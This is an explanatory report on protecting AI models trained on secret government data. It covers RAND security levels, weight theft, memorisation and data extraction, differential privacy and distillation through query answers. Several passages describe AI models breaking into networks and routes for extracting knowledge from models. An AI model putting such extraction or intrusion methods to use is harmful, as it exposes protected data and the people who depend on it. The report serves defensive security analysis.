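The security level a model needs depends on who is likely to try to steal it. The Colorado company with the composite measurements might need only level 3 if the most likely thief is a competitor. A foreign state would have reason to make stealing a model trained on nuclear weapons records a top priority, so that model would need level 5.

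The speed limit at level 4 works because weights are much larger than answers. Suppose the hardware limits output to 100 kilobytes a second, which is enough for several hundred text answers at once. Copying out a terabyte of weights would take almost four months. But a model with 8 billion weights occupies about 16 gigabytes, which would take less than two days. Scientific models are often this small, so they would need a much tighter limit. RAND's experts also disagreed about the measure, and some thought it both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

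In 2024 RAND concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts it consulted largely agreed on the lower levels but not on the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses that are hard to test.

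A nonprofit task force has since drafted a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in enclaves, each in a single building, on a network with no outside connection. It wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and warns that work on buildings and chips has to start years ahead. It is unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government.

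Under the draft, any large transfer out of an enclave would have to be made on encrypted drives, which would be awkward for a project like Chandler. The task force says this may make training across several sites infeasible. Couriers could carry the drives, but a training run with eight rounds would take dozens of deliveries.

### How well the leading developers protect their weights

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be at about RAND's security level 3 (SL-3). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises a December 2026 Financial Times report that security assessments put both companies at or below that level. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who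 has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, as Mehta also notes. This is better evidence than the anonymous sources, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

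*Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that staff of the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI during security testing in September 2026 and reached private code. Access to code does not imply access to weights, which OpenAI presumably guards more closely. According to CSIS, OpenAI has also reported earlier breaches aimed at details of its model designs.

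RAND's scale may also be going out of date, because AI is making attackers more capable. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, working on their own, broke into a simulated company network that Britain's AI Security Institute had hardened. The institute had not planted a way in. An isolated enclave is presumably harder to break into than a simulated company network. But if models with this skill become cheap to run, criminals could attempt operations that only a government could carry out in 2024, and the protections listed for level 3 would no longer be enough to stop them.

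None of this directly exposes classified data, because the models that handle it run separately from the companies' ordinary servers.

### What weight security leaves open

RAND deliberately left the protection of training data and the misuse of legitimate access out of its study, and both omissions matter a great deal for a model trained on secrets.

| How knowledge escapes | Does securing the weights help? | What else helps |
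|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | Yes | Keeping fewer copies |
| The model reproduces its training text | Only against people who would need the weights to extract it | Removing repeated passages, and differential privacy |
| Permitted users collect ordinary answers | Very little | Choosing users carefully, limiting their questions, or leaving the data out of training |

### How much a model memorises

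A model can produce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it, because it may have worked the sentence out, as it can with a sum it has never met before. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) therefore measured memorisation by compression. If a passage can be written in fewer bits using the trained model than using a good general model, the saving is what the trained model remembers about that passage in particular.

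They started with random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so anything a model retained had to be memorised. However much random data they used, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that would be

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 2.88 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 3.6 gigabytes.

Sandia's first batch of data for Chandler was about 150 million tokens. RAND estimates that four tokens make about three words, so the batch is roughly 112 million words, or 0.6 gigabytes of plain text. The model could store about six times that much. The margin is actually larger, because a model needs to store only what it cannot already predict. If it already gives the right token a probability of one in four, each token takes two bits to store, and the batch takes about 0.04 gigabytes.

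This shows the model has the capacity to store the batch, but it is no evidence that the model did so. The figure of 3.6 bits per weight comes from models with at most 20 million weights, 400 times fewer than in the example. The figure also varies with the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight in a different set-up, which would still be enough to store 0.8 gigabytes. More importantly, the small models trained on the same strings hundreds of times, whereas the weapons laboratories' test on public papers used two passes. A model like Llama 3 has also already trained on trillions of tokens, which may have used up most of its capacity.

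Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text. When the training set was very small, a model given the first half of any passage from it could reproduce the second half exactly. As the set grew beyond the model's capacity, the model memorised less and learned more general patterns. With enough text and no duplicates, it reproduced passages from its training data no more often than passages it had never trained on. So training a new model only on a small archive would carry a much higher risk of leaking text than mixing the archive into a huge general dataset. The risk from continued pretraining probably falls somewhere in between.

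Identifying whether a passage was in the training data is easier than extracting it. In some cases a simple test identified training passages with a score of 0.97 out of 1, even though researchers could not extract any text. Being identified this way would matter to a volunteer in a genetic study, but it usually matters much less whether a reactor manual was in the training data.

Google also tests its Gemma models, whose weights are public, for memorised text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that near copies were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones. A filter that blocks only exact matches would therefore miss most of the memorised text, and a near copy of a weapons report is about as harmful as an exact one. The tests found no personal information in the memorised passages, though Google had filtered some personal information out of the training data for earlier Gemma models.

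### Differential privacy and what it costs

Differential privacy is the standard way to guarantee that a model reveals little about any single training example. During training, a program caps how far each example can change the weights and adds random noise to every update. The finished model is then almost as likely to have come from the same data without that example. For any set of possible models,

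P(result with the example) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases the first term does not cover.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion weights that was pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its ε is at most 2, so studying the model can raise the odds that a certain passage was in the training data by a factor of at most *e*², or about 7.4. A spy who initially thought there was a 1% chance that the passage was included could not justifiably raise that estimate above about 7%, however closely they studied the model. This holds even if the spy has stolen the weights, which is a great advantage over refusals and limits on use.

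Researchers gave VaultGemma the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no exact or near copies in its continuations. Every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with produced some.

The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, and counts repeated sequences separately. If the same fact appears in *k* sequences, the factor grows to about *e*^(2*k*), which is roughly 400 for three sequences and over a million for seven. A laboratory that had described a component in a hundred reports would get practically no protection for it.

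The method is meant to let a model learn what many records have in common. It suits medical records, which each belong to a different person, provided that nobody's record is spread over many sequences. It is less suited to weapons knowledge, which is spread across an entire archive. Kotevska and colleagues mention related work on scientific AI that often aims to protect an institution rather than a record, but a guarantee that covered a whole laboratory's files would require far more noise.

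Even the narrower guarantee is expensive. These scores are percentages:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion, from 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General-knowledge quiz | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma to be about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's data and older training methods.

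The loss is greatest for rare facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then asked it to write articles on some of the same topics. On AI topics that were new to the model, an automated check rated 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning. With differential privacy, the figure was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% without fine-tuning, so it apparently learned nothing useful about these topics at the stricter setting, ε = 8.

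The private models made up false claims instead of leaving out what they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a private model learned a fact only after several repetitions, and that under stricter settings even many repetitions were not enough.

One of the best reasons to train on a government archive is to recover forgotten experiments that someone recorded only once. Differential privacy undermines this because it would hide those results from the model's own users as well as from a spy.

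### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can distil a model without its weights by training another model on its answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in September 2026 that Chinese AI companies were doing this to leading American models.

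RAND counts distillation among its 38 attack routes and, from level 3 upwards, recommends limiting how many questions each account can ask. The draft level 5 standard also treats a model's outputs as assets to protect. These measures make it slower to copy a general model, because reproducing its many abilities takes a huge number of answers.

Hardware limits on outgoing data would do less to protect a narrow scientific model. For a model that predicts the strength of one family of alloys, ten thousand predictions might be enough to train a rough copy. At ten bytes each, they total 100 kilobytes, which the hardware limit in the earlier example would let out in one second. Limiting the number of questions would work better, but an honest engineer searching for a good alloy might need as many predictions as someone copying the model.

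Stealing the weights is often unnecessary, because one answer from the model contains the secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to AI companies' techniques for building better models, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. The same is true of a laboratory's know-how once a model can explain it.

### How security reduces the benefit

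These risks lead to an argument against training on sensitive data at all:

1. If a model has learned from sensitive data, its theft does more harm.
2. Its owner therefore needs stronger security.
3. Stronger security means that fewer people can use the model.
4. The model then does less good, so there was less reason to train it on the data.

Let *n* be the number of people who may use the model, *g* the average extra benefit each gets from the sensitive data, *p* the chance that the knowledge escapes and *L* the extra harm if it does. Leaving aside the cost of the security itself, training on the data is worthwhile only if

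*n* × *g* > *p* × *L*

Better security lowers *p*, but it lowers *n* too.

The third step has some support. RAND wrote that companies would need more research before they could secure a model at level 5 and still offer it to customers. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main user of their standard to be a company whose models are worth more for its own research than as a product. Rosen warned that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow model development.

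Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. A company with an ordinary commercial model could in principle do that and still have a million customers, because few people need to handle the weights however many use the model. If the model was trained on secrets, though, customers would receive those secrets in its answers, so the owner has to restrict the customers too, and that restriction is what really reduces *n*.

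The argument is strongest for data with many civilian users. Data on high-temperature alloys could help engineers at thousands of companies, and most of that benefit is lost if the model stays in an enclave. If weapons records mainly help 2,000 weapons scientists, a model that only they can use keeps nearly all the benefit, so the fourth step of the argument is weak.

### Do government enclaves already solve the problem?

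Supporters of training inside the government reply that the secret files are already in enclaves and only cleared staff may read them. They argue that anyone who could steal the model could probably steal the files, so the government needs no new security and loses no users. RAND's level 5 calls for protection equivalent to the rules for the most closely held top secret information, which parts of the government already follow.

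But training one model on all the files combines information that their owners kept apart. Suppose three laboratories each hold a third of an archive, and each has a 1% chance per year of a serious breach. On average, they lose 1% of the archive a year. If they train one model on the whole archive and each keeps a copy, a breach at any of them exposes what the model learned from all three. In the worst case, what the model learned is as valuable as the files, and the expected loss rises to about 3% a year, even though no laboratory has become less secure.

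The government also cannot assume that the chance of a breach is negligible. In December 2026, hackers linked to China were suspected of using an AI tool to get into several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Those networks may not have been classified, but CSIS cautions that even the isolated networks used for nuclear weapons work are not immune.

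The laboratories could avoid much of the extra risk by keeping the finished model at one site, letting cleared staff elsewhere query it over a classified network, and destroying the copies left over from training. In the example, the expected loss would then be about 1.7% a year. The risk would still be higher during training, because federated learning requires a copy at every site.
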